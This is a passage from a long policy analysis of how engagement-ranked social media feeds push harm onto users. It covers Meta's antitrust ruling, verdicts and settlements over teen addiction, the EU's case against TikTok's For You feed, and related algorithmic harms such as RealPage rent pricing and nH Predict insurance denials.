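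In one version of the model, competition can limit the harm. If neither platform has an advantage and enough users are rational, there is an equilibrium in which neither shows harmful content. Cooper and Arnao's remedies, such as making platforms interoperate, could bring the market closer to this case, but reaching it would also require enough users who respond to harm.

Personalization weakens the protection that rational users give to naive ones. If platforms can tell groups of users apart, they compete for each group separately, and a mostly naive group gets the harmful feed even if most users in other groups are rational. Meta already does something similar with advertising. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, it adjusts the number of ads for each person and shows more to the people it predicts will reduce their use least.

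### What happened when TikTok arrived

TikTok gave Meta the kind of competition that is supposed to limit the harm. Young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread among them. By 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok had reduced Facebook use by 17 to 26 percent among people who had downloaded it. A document for Meta's board predicted that TikTok's growth would cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue. These figures come from the court's November 2025 ruling in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta.

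Meta responded with Reels, and YouTube with Shorts. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three products were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". Between early 2023 and early 2025, the share of time Americans spent watching Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* quotes the judge as saying that Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and expected to spend about $4.5 billion in 2025.

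Users seem to have gained something from this rivalry. When Meta withheld Reels from a control group, Instagram users who had Reels spent 48 percent more time on the app, opened it over 10 percent more often and were about 5 percent less likely to stop using it. Ads also make up a smaller share of what Meta shows in Reels than in the rest of its apps, which the FTC itself attributed to competition in short videos.

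In Ichihashi and Kim's model, making a service more addictive makes people less willing to join it, but in the experiment, Reels made people less likely to leave. So for users who understood the harm, Reels can't simply have made the same app more addictive. Reels may have improved the app. But naive users in the model by Banchio and colleagues would also stay for a harmful feed, and the experiment can't distinguish them from satisfied customers.

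Competition seems to have worked best on what users notice immediately, such as the share of ads in a feed. The ruling contains no indication that it reduced late-night scrolling or other harms that users might not connect with a feed. TikTok, the successful entrant, was hardly a healthier alternative. In the study of American college students, TikTok users would have paid more to have everyone quit TikTok than Instagram users would have paid to have everyone quit Instagram.

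Cooper and Arnao anticipate the objection that TikTok shows competition at work. They reply that TikTok found better ways to predict engagement, and its rivals copied them. No firm had to compete on whether users were glad to have watched, because all the big ones sold ads and faced the same incentives.

An experiment by John List, an expert witness for Meta, shows where people go when they use an app less. He recorded the phone use of 6,000 people for four weeks, then paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. They cut it by about two-thirds. YouTube gained the most time of any individual app, whether people were paid to cut Facebook or Instagram. The other of those two apps came second, and TikTok came third.

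The court concluded that the apps compete with one another, and the experiment is good evidence for that. The results are less encouraging about harm, because people who left one engagement-ranked feed mostly went to others, including one that Meta also owned. When a user leaves Facebook because its feed upsets her, Meta loses less money if she spends the evening on Instagram.

### What the court decided about quality

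The FTC tried to show that Meta had used market power to make its apps worse. The agency argued that because Facebook and Instagram are free, a drop in quality amounted to a price rise. In its post-trial brief, the FTC (2025) said that Meta had tripled the number of ads it showed American users without materially reducing their use of the apps.

The court agreed that users dislike ads, but found the dislike slight. Users who saw no ads on Facebook spent just 7 percent more time there. The judge also found that the apps had improved overall, because ads had become more relevant and Meta had added many features.

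The FTC also argued that Meta showed users too few posts from friends, though users said in surveys that they wanted more. Facebook had tested this by showing some users 20 percent more content from friends and others 20 percent less. Time spent barely changed in either group. The judge took this as evidence that users' behavior didn't match what they said they wanted.

If showing more friends' posts left viewing time unchanged, the same result also suggests that Facebook could have given users what they asked for without losing engagement. The shortage of friends' posts would limit how many more it could show, but Facebook found enough for a 20 percent increase in the test.

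The judge's ruling didn't settle whether more competition would have produced better apps. He acknowledged that Meta's apps, even if they had improved, might be worse than they would be with more rivals, but called direct proof of this "elusive". He required the FTC to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, so he didn't decide whether it had one before TikTok arrived. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports that Meta's share of time spent was below 50 percent and appeared to be falling. The FTC appealed, according to the website techyes.

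### The demand for other kinds of feed

If many people wanted a calmer feed, a service that offered one should attract them. So far, the signs of demand are mixed. About 24 percent of participants in the 2023 experiment on X had already chosen the newest-first feed, which was free and took one tap to select. When European regulators required Meta to offer versions without ads, at €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps, fewer than 0.01 percent of users subscribed. Those subscriptions are a poor test of whether people would pay for a better feed, because they removed the ads but kept the engagement ranking.

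The growth of services such as Bluesky, which lets users choose among feeds, is also hard to interpret. A service may stay small because few people want it, or because many people want it but won't join without their friends. If Cooper and Arnao are right, even a better service will struggle to grow, so slow growth alone can't show that they are wrong.

Fast growth wouldn't necessarily show that competition is helping, either. Banchio and colleagues suggest, only as an illustration, that people sensitive to harmful content may be leaving X for Meta's Threads or Bluesky, while X caters more to those who remain. If so, the people who leave may find a better feed, but those who stay will get a worse one, and both groups would still take part in the same elections and public arguments.

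### Software that chooses a platform for the user

An AI agent could make switching between platforms much easier by asking several of them for recommendations and picking the best one. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models such an agent. In the model, each platform offers an item whose true value to the user is between 0 and 1, but the platform can describe the item as better than it is. The agent sees only the descriptions until the user has tried an item.

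Suppose a user's current platform offers items worth 0.6 to her, and three others offer items worth 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. A well-informed agent would choose the platform worth 0.9. But if every platform claims a value of 1, the agent can only choose at random among the four, and the user gets 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 she would get by staying. No platform gains by being the only honest one, since the agent would choose it less often if it claimed a lower value.

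Zheng and colleagues let the agent record how much each platform exaggerates. If a platform claimed 1 for the item worth 0.3, the agent can subtract 0.7 from that platform's next claim. A platform that always exaggerates by the same amount soon stops fooling the agent. The agent can therefore make good choices even if no platform becomes honest.

Learning takes time, because the agent checks only one platform with each choice. Zheng and colleagues prove that the user will do at least as well on average as on her old platform after a number of choices equal to

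(number of platforms × cost of learning about each) / (gain from accurate choice − allowance for changing exaggeration)

In the simplest case, the agent relies entirely on its latest experience with each platform, and the loss from learning is at most 1. With a gain of 0.1 and steady exaggeration, 100 choices are enough for the guarantee to hold with ten platforms, and 200 with twenty. In the paper's standard simulation setting, if a platform's exaggeration varied by only 0.02, the allowance for that variation would cancel a gain of 0.1 and the guarantee would disappear. But the guarantee is conservative. In one simulation, users were clearly ahead after 128 choices, although the formula required 1,465.

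In a larger simulation with artificial users and items, agents that didn't check claims left users worse off than on their original platform, however many platforms there were. When agents did check claims, the average user was ahead by 0.048 after 4,096 rounds, but about a third were still worse off than before. A second simulation divided real Amazon products among invented platforms. Checking again improved the agents' choices, but didn't clearly leave users better off than if they had stayed on their original platform. The result was positive when the researchers used product ratings to estimate value.

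Social media would be harder for such an agent than shopping. The model assumes that the agent learns exactly how much each item was worth to the user, and that platforms earn more when users get more value. A feed agent would have to find out whether someone was glad to have watched a video. If it judged this by viewing time, it would make the same mistake as the platforms.

An agent that measured harm well could make a naive user behave like a rational one. In the model by Banchio and colleagues, if only a few people had such agents, others would benefit little because the incumbent would keep exploiting them. If most people had agents, even those without one could get a milder feed. Nothing in either model would lead the agent to protect people outside the app, since it works for its user.

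An agent could also limit how long its user spends on each service, which would address the problem that Ichihashi and Kim describe. They find that a limit on total screen time can make services less addictive, but firms still compete for the time it allows. A separate limit for each service, set at the time a person would spend there if no service were addictive, would remove firms' incentive to add addictive features. One person's limits wouldn't change what firms build, though, so services would become less addictive only if most users adopted such limits.

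## Costs returned to the firms by courts and regulators

A court can make a platform pay for harm even if no user leaves and no rival offers anything better. A successful lawsuit shifts part of the cost from other people back to the firm, which raises the internalized share.

The share of the harm's cost that lawsuits return to a firm depends on how many of the people harmed win a case. If one in fifty wins, and each is awarded the amount they lost, lawsuits return 2 percent of the total. If courts double every award, they return 4 percent. This is one argument for punitive damages, which make the firm pay more than the victim lost. Fines work similarly, but depend on the chance of enforcement rather than the chance of losing in court.

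Courts and regulators can also order a firm to change its product. This doesn't require anyone to estimate the harm in dollars, but it works only if the firm obeys. In August 2026, lawyers for four American states questioned an Instagram design director about a 2023 slide deck he had co-written on responding to regulation. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine," according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). He said he didn't remember writing it. The slide is consistent with the Meta document that weighed revenue from scam ads against the likely penalties, but it doesn't establish how often the company accepted fines instead of complying.

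### From the post to the product

In the United States, Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. If a girl's lawyer argues that videos about dieting made her ill, the platform can answer that other people made the videos. That answer is much weaker against a claim that autoplay kept her watching until two in the morning, because the company built autoplay and it works the same way whatever the video shows.

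Plaintiffs have therefore challenged product design. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, explains that the states suing Meta relied on consumer protection law to challenge the company's product design, business practices and public statements. The states objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, like counts and filters that alter people's appearance.

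A firm designs its ranking algorithm, but the algorithm's effect on a user depends on the posts it selects, so a claim about ranking comes closer to the content that Section 230 protects. That may be why the American cases have dealt more with autoplay and notifications than with ranking formulas.

### Verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

The first of these suits to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. A 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. After a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).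 Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. During the trial, their lawyers had repeatedly asked whether the evidence included user content that Section 230 protects. If the appeal court decides it did, many similar suits will be at risk of failing.

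The jury had to decide only what happened to K.G.M., so its verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments. The case is expensive because so many other plaintiffs are waiting, and 3,000 verdicts of the same size would cost Meta $12.6 billion. However, many of their claims may be weaker than hers. *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the next two teenagers whose cases the Los Angeles court selected for trial either settled or dropped their claims.

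New Mexico sued Meta under its own consumer protection law. The case centred on child sexual exploitation as well as addiction. On 24 March a jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total, according to pq-cybarg's *Meta / Facebook / Instagram*, an online record of the litigation. That implies 75,000 violations. In August the court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people, which brought the total to more than $900 million. Meta is challenging the judgments.

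In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion, after a jury found that the company had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. The penalty is larger than any a court has ordered Meta to pay over its feeds, but it doesn't concern feed design.

When penalties are set per violation, the total depends on what a court counts as a violation, so a firm may pay far more or far less than the cost of the harm it did. Before its August trial against the states, Meta warned that it could face penalties of more than $1.4 trillion. At New Mexico's rate of $5,000 per violation, that would take 280 million violations. A firm that expects to pay too much may drop features that do more good than harm.

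School districts have sued as well. A lawsuit is one of the few ways a school can recover the cost of hiring counsellors for distressed pupils, because it can't put pressure on Instagram by closing its own account. The first district chosen for a federal trial, Breathitt County Schools in Kentucky, settled with Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube before a trial due in June. Hundreds of districts and individuals still have claims in the same court, where the next test trial should begin in February 2027.

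### What Meta agreed to change

On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled with most American states. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the agreement that day as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

Meta must pay $1.2 billion a year for ten years, and about $500 million a year more if its competitors take on similar duties. Published totals differ partly because Texas has a separate settlement. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion and the Texas settlement at just over $1 billion, which together come to about $18 billion. Meta's figure of $12.7 billion in guaranteed payments appears to include Texas, while the states' figures of $12.1 to $12.2 billion appear to leave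 it out. For the same reason, the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) counts 51 attorneys general as signatories, while Meta counts 52.

The terms cover Facebook and Instagram users aged 13 to 17.

| Feature | Under the judgment |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit |
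| Night use | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent allows it |
| Notifications | Silent during school hours, except for direct messages |
| Like counts | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can make that the default |
| Ranking | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, and parents can make it the default |
| Infinite scroll | Remains, with a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling |

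Accounts conflict on whether the agreement curbs infinite scroll, the design that gives a feed no end. Rossini lists it among the features the agreement curbs. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, says the agreement doesn't address it. King's description is closer to the terms, because the prompts interrupt scrolling but the feed still has no end.

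The judgment also keeps engagement ranking as the default, so teenagers or their parents must opt in to the chronological feed, whereas like counts are hidden by default. Meta's data on hidden like counts suggest that this matters, because many more people use a protective setting when it is the default. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, objects that the judgment relies too much on parents instead of confronting algorithms "designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms".

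Meta's time limit is firmer than TikTok's was, because teenagers can't turn it off, but it is also generous. The teenagers in TikTok's test averaged less than two hours a day even without a limit, and someone who spent that long on Instagram and Facebook combined would never reach Meta's limit. It will mostly affect the heaviest users. They may also be the ones at greatest risk, so a small effect on average use wouldn't prove that the limit had failed.

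Much depends on whether Meta can identify teenagers, and it has a year to start distinguishing adults, teenagers and children under 13 to specified standards of accuracy. Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways around the parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* cites critics who say users may lose privacy and anonymity with better age checks.

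An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report problems directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The audits continue for five years, half the length of the agreement. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects the states will have to keep the reports confidential, so parents would learn little from them about how safe the apps are.

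### Terms that depend on rivals

Meta's full obligations take effect only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept "substantively equivalent obligations" and comparable payments. The time limit would then fall from two hours to one, the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both would last ten years. Otherwise, Meta has committed to a time limit and night block for only five years. The stricter limits depend on the same condition as the extra money, although Daily Journal describes them as starting automatically in the sixth year.

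Rivals can meet the condition by settling with the states, by becoming subject to equivalent laws or by complying voluntarily in a way others can verify. The extra payments begin state by state. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* says TikTok and YouTube would have to split a sum equal to Meta's contingent payment, while Axios' *Meta agrees to $17 billion deal* says they would have to pay about $5 billion each. TikTok has since settled with Alabama, but one company's settlement isn't enough to meet the condition.

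A new app can undo the condition even after the existing rivals have met it, if it works much like the others and has at least five million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. Meta has reason to want this protection after what happened with TikTok.

Meta (2026) says the protections will be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. It argued in an open letter that teenagers restricted on one app simply move to another. In the 2020 deactivation study, adults did spend most of the freed time on other apps. Teenagers who switch to TikTok after reaching Meta's limit may be no better off.

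Others see the clause as a move against competitors. Philip Yannella, a lawyer interviewed in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026), called it savvy tactical lawyering. Rossini points out that if the new rules make Meta's apps less profitable, imposing them on rivals keeps Meta from bearing the cost alone. The clause also gives the states a financial incentive of about $5 billion to pursue TikTok and YouTube.

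The tactical reading is plausible because an extra $500 million a year is about 0.2 percent of Meta's current revenue. If binding its rivals saved Meta more than that in revenue, the larger payment would be worth making, not counting the cost of the stricter time limits.

The two explanations could both be true. If teenagers move to other apps, a limit on Meta alone would cost it revenue and protect few of them, so both Meta and the states have reason to want the limit to apply to every platform. Models of competition for attention predict that a platform will accept a shared restriction more readily than one that binds it alone. Meta's interest differs from the public's if its rivals refuse the limit, because Meta then keeps the money and the weaker rules.

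Gioino contrasts this clause with one in the 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies, which cut the companies' payments if they lost market share to firms that hadn't signed. She describes the two clauses as working in opposite ways, but under both, the firms that sign pay less while others stay out. A tobacco company had to lose customers before its payments fell, whereas Meta pays the lower amount from the start, even if it loses no teenagers to TikTok.

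Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the extra payments would ever come due, since the other companies weren't part of the lawsuit. The lawyers replied that several states were suing those companies or pursuing laws that could impose similar duties. She decided not to prolong the litigation "for a tweak".

A settlement may also impose changes that a law couldn't. AEI reports that critics say some of the changes would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if a statute required them. If they are right, rivals who refuse to settle may be able to resist the same rules in court.

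### The size of the bill

Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.60 billion, an annual rate of about $258 billion. The guaranteed $1.2 billion a year is 0.46 percent of that, or less than two days' revenue. Including the contingent payments raises the share to 0.66 percent. Rossini estimates that the full $17 billion is roughly 1 percent of Meta's expected revenue over the decade, but that implies average revenue of only $170 billion a year. If revenue keeps growing, the share will fall below today's figure.

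By the earlier estimate, 5 percent more viewing time would bring Meta $12.6 billion in one year, slightly more than the states are guaranteed over ten years. Rob Lalka, a business professor quoted by Gioino, calculated that the national deal comes to $40 to $50 per resident, about a tenth of what New Mexico had won per resident by August.

According to Axios, Meta's shares edged up after the settlement was announced, even though the company expected a $10 billion charge that it hadn't included in its forecasts. Rossini writes that the stock "took a hit" but gives no figure or date. Shares can rise after a costly settlement if investors had feared a larger loss. For example, if investors had seen a 5 percent chance of a $400 billion penalty, the expected loss would have been $20 billion, and a $10 billion settlement would have been good news.

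The internalized share is the returned cost divided by the harm, so none of these ratios to revenue measures it. Payments of $1.2 billion a year would be 0.46 percent of Meta's revenue. They would return 60 percent of the harm if Meta's apps did $2 billion of harm a year to American teenagers, but 5 percent if the apps did $24 billion. Nobody has a good estimate of the harm to minors, because the experiments that put a dollar value on overuse studied adults.

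The timing also makes the comparison difficult. Meta will pay in the coming years for what it allegedly did in the past, and any payment for harm done next year will depend on future suits. It owes the guaranteed $1.2 billion a year whether its feeds get better or worse. These payments return some of the cost of old decisions but don't by themselves make the next harmful ranking change less profitable, so deterrence depends on the design rules and the threat of another lawsuit.

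That threat remains, because the judgment covers only the states' claims. In October, Meta faced a second Los Angeles trial over claims by two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who said they had developed compulsive habits after joining the platforms at about age nine. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before the trial, and with K.D.B. on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both, which left Snap as the only defendant.

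Settlements compensate plaintiffs without the delay of an appeal, but they keep evidence out of public view. Rossini notes that the Oakland settlement ended a trial that was revealing internal documents on Meta's research about young users. Without such documents, it is harder to estimate the harm or learn which fixes the company rejected.

### Europe's case against the For You feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks from legal content. European regulators can therefore challenge a ranking algorithm more directly than American plaintiffs have. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, issued three preliminary findings against TikTok.

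The first came in February and concerned addictive design. The Commission found that features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok's screen-time tools weren't enough. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission objected to how TikTok protects minors' accounts.

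On 6 November the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's For You feed itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with a kind of video, the more of that kind the algorithm recommends. The Commission argues that when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, this repetition can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. Officials said that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

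Investigators chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those showing what someone eats in a day. One such video may be harmless, but officials argue that hundreds in a row are not. A moderator who judges each video separately would find nothing to remove, so only the algorithm or someone who examines the whole sequence can detect the problem.

The Commission obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments, but in the Commission's view it hadn't analysed them properly or set up adequate safeguards.

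Outsiders can't yet judge how strong this evidence is, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. It is also easier to show that a feed repeats sad videos than that the repetition makes viewers sadder, because unhappy people may seek such videos out. The experiment in which hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health is a reason to test whether a remedy helps.

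TikTok did not immediately respond to Martin's request for comment on the November findings. None of the three findings is final, and the company can examine the evidence and contest it. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of annual worldwide revenue. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, doesn't publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025. The maximum fine on that revenue would be about $11 billion, nearly as much as Meta's guaranteed payments over ten years.

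A single fine of 6 percent of revenue might not be enough to make TikTok change its feed. In an experiment during the 2020 election, newest-first ranking cut the time people spent on Facebook by 20 percent. If giving up engagement ranking cost TikTok a similar share of its revenue, paying the fine would be cheaper than complying. Repeated fines or a less costly remedy could make complying the cheaper option.

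The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This could help a teenager who watches videos about dieting but wants to stop seeing them, though it would do less for one who asks for more. The approach is also limited in practice because platforms collect few survey answers and predict the rest poorly.

Martin also describes the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Nobody can know whether those changes would have protected him. Researchers recommend long-running control groups to detect harms that develop slowly, but when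 a firm already expects a change to protect people, the control group goes without that protection.

In September the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Because of the word "solely", a platform that gave survey answers 1 percent of the weight in its formula might comply without changing what children see.

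### Taxes and age limits

A tax could discourage engagement ranking without a regulator having to inspect each feed. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, study a tax on social interactions such as likes and shares. In their model, a platform ranks posts by popularity:

popularity = clicks + η × (likes and shares)

The platform chooses η, the extra weight on interactions. Suppose one post gets 100 clicks and 10 shares, and another gets 80 clicks and 30 shares. The first ranks higher when η is 0, but the second overtakes it once η exceeds 1. In the model, people with extreme views like and share more than moderates do, so a higher weight promotes posts they agree with. Germano and colleagues show that this raises engagement, but also misinformation and polarization.

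The platform wants a high weight because it gains from engagement. With a tax on each interaction, it raises the weight only until the next increase would add as much tax as revenue. If a higher weight would bring in $10 million and generate a billion more likes and shares, a tax of more than one cent on each would make the change unprofitable.

The tax applies to interactions whether or not they cause harm, so a platform would pay as much when a user congratulates a friend on a new baby as when a user spreads a false rumour. It would also give platforms a reason to rank by viewing time instead, because someone could watch videos until three in the morning without tapping anything and generate no tax.

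Germano and colleagues support their account of ranking with surveys from Italy and the United States. They find that Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" update contributed to ideological extremism and affective polarization. They compare people who used Facebook or formed their opinions online with people who didn't, before and after the update. These groups weren't randomly assigned, so other events may have affected them differently. The surveys don't test the tax, whose effects remain a prediction of the model.

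A tax on advertising revenue would be simpler to collect but less precise. If a harmful feed earns $100 million a year more than a safer one, a 10 percent tax reduces the advantage to $90 million, and the firm still prefers the harmful feed. If the harmful feed also costs the firm $50 million a year in lawsuits and departing users, the tax would have to exceed 50 percent to change the firm's choice. A lower tax might still help indirectly by making subscriptions more attractive, since subscribers pay less for an app that makes them worse off.

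Age limits keep some users off the feed altogether. Australia bans social media for under-16s, and the consent judgment requires Meta to strengthen its detection of children under 13. The evidence for such limits is still mostly indirect. College students in the TikTok study would have paid for everyone to quit the app together, but not to quit alone. That is one reason to think a ban on a whole age group could help where individual choice fails, by letting teenagers stay off social media without being left out.

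Those students, though, were adults valuing a month's break on one campus. A national ban also has to work on teenagers who know how to give a false birth date. If half of a school class gets around it, the other half loses the app and is still left out of what their classmates do there.

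## How often other delegated decisions follow the same pattern

Nobody has measured how often a delegated decision harms other people and profits the firm. Researchers would need a random sample of algorithmic decisions, with an estimate of the harm and the firm's gain for each error. They currently have collections of news stories, which over-represent some errors and miss others.

An error that costs the firm money is often fixed before anyone outside hears of it. For example, an engineer might notice that a shop's software has ordered too many umbrellas and change a setting without telling anyone. Harm spread thinly over many people is also easy to miss, because no one loses enough to complain. Suppose firms make 1,000 errors that hurt themselves and 1,000 that hurt others, so that 50 percent of all errors hurt others. If reporters find 20 of the first group and 100 of the second, 83 percent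 of known errors will have hurt others. If the harm to others is so diffuse that reporters find only five of the second group, the figure will be 20 percent.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorted the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 by who built the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. Users were harmed in 35 percent of incidents. In 39 percent, the victims included members of the public doing things they couldn't opt out of, such as walking down the street or visiting a hospital.

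These percentages don't measure how often harmful errors profit the firm, because the database doesn't record its gains or losses. Richards and colleagues also warn that the incidents aren't representative, since nearly all come from English-language news reports.

The database offers better evidence on how firms respond. Among 48 incidents tagged as having a response, the researchers found only five reports in which a developer or deployer had publicly acknowledged the problem without being prompted. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened an official investigation within a month when it harmed an organisation in a later incident. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but firms plausibly respond more fully to victims who can cause them trouble.

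### Errors that cost the firm

In the third quarter of 2021, the property company Zillow took a write-down of about $304 million on houses it had overpaid for. In November it announced that it would stop buying houses and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, found its mistake much faster. According to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. On 1 August 2012, the eighth server began running an obsolete function. While processing 212 customer orders, it sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. Outside investors had to rescue it within days, and the commission later fined it $12 million.

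Knight made this error even though it had good reason to avoid it. Before trading began, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a fault, but nobody acted on them. A firm that bears a large share of the losses from its errors can still make them, but it has a strong reason to stop them once it notices.

### Rents set by shared software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how the software used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The department also alleged that built-in rules, called guardrails, tended to push rents higher than they would be in a competitive market.

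To judge whether a rent is a delegation error, the fair comparison is with what landlords would charge if they set rents independently, not with what tenants would prefer. Competition normally keeps a landlord near that level, but a higher rent can become profitable when competing landlords use the same software and raise their rents together. Suppose a landlord with 100 flats follows a recommendation to raise the rent from $1,500 to $1,575. If ten tenants leave for cheaper buildings nearby, monthly income falls from $150,000 to $141,750. If the nearby buildings raise their rents too, perhaps only two tenants leave, and income rises to $154,350.

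ProPublica reported in 2022 that RealPage's software was helping landlords set rents in a way legal experts thought could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Renters soon sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. The Justice Department sued in August 2024 and reached a settlement in November 2025. A judge has approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV, a North Carolina television station.

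Under the settlement, RealPage generally can't use competitors' confidential data to recommend a rent. It can still train its models on such data if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. Any limits the software places on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage pays no financial penalty and admits no wrongdoing, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, called the company "part of the solution to addressing the cost of housing", as quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

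The renters' case has cost the defendants more. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. Landlords have also settled with some governments. Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor, for example, reached a $7 million deal with nine states (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

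These sums look small next to one estimate of the harm. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers calculated that pricing algorithms had cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023, or about $70 a month for each affected flat. The renters' settlement covers just over seven years. If the harm had been that large every year, the landlords would be returning a little over 1 percent of it. The true share is probably higher, because fewer landlords used such software in the earlier years and the council's model may overstate its effect. But even if the harm was only a fifth as large, the share would be less than 7 percent.

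### Algorithms and insurance coverage

Medicare Advantage lets older Americans get their public health insurance through private companies. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer usually saves money when it refuses to cover an expensive stay in a nursing facility. If the refusal is wrong, the patient either goes without care or pays for it out of pocket.

UnitedHealth, which owns one of the largest of these insurers, faces a class action over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with past patients. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. Potter, a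 critic of the industry, also reports that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the length the program predicted.

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides anything. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators use the program to plan discharges and to help choose dates for reviewing a patient's case. It says that coordinators can approve care, but only physicians can refuse it, after looking at each case individually and without relying on the prediction. The prediction could still influence coverage indirectly, because a review date affects when a physician first considers ending it.

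The court hasn't decided who is right. In 2025 it dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to hand over documents about the program's purpose and any savings it had projected for this kind of care when it bought naviHealth, but not the program's source code. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) schedules the case to be ready for trial around December 2027, four years after the plaintiffs filed it.

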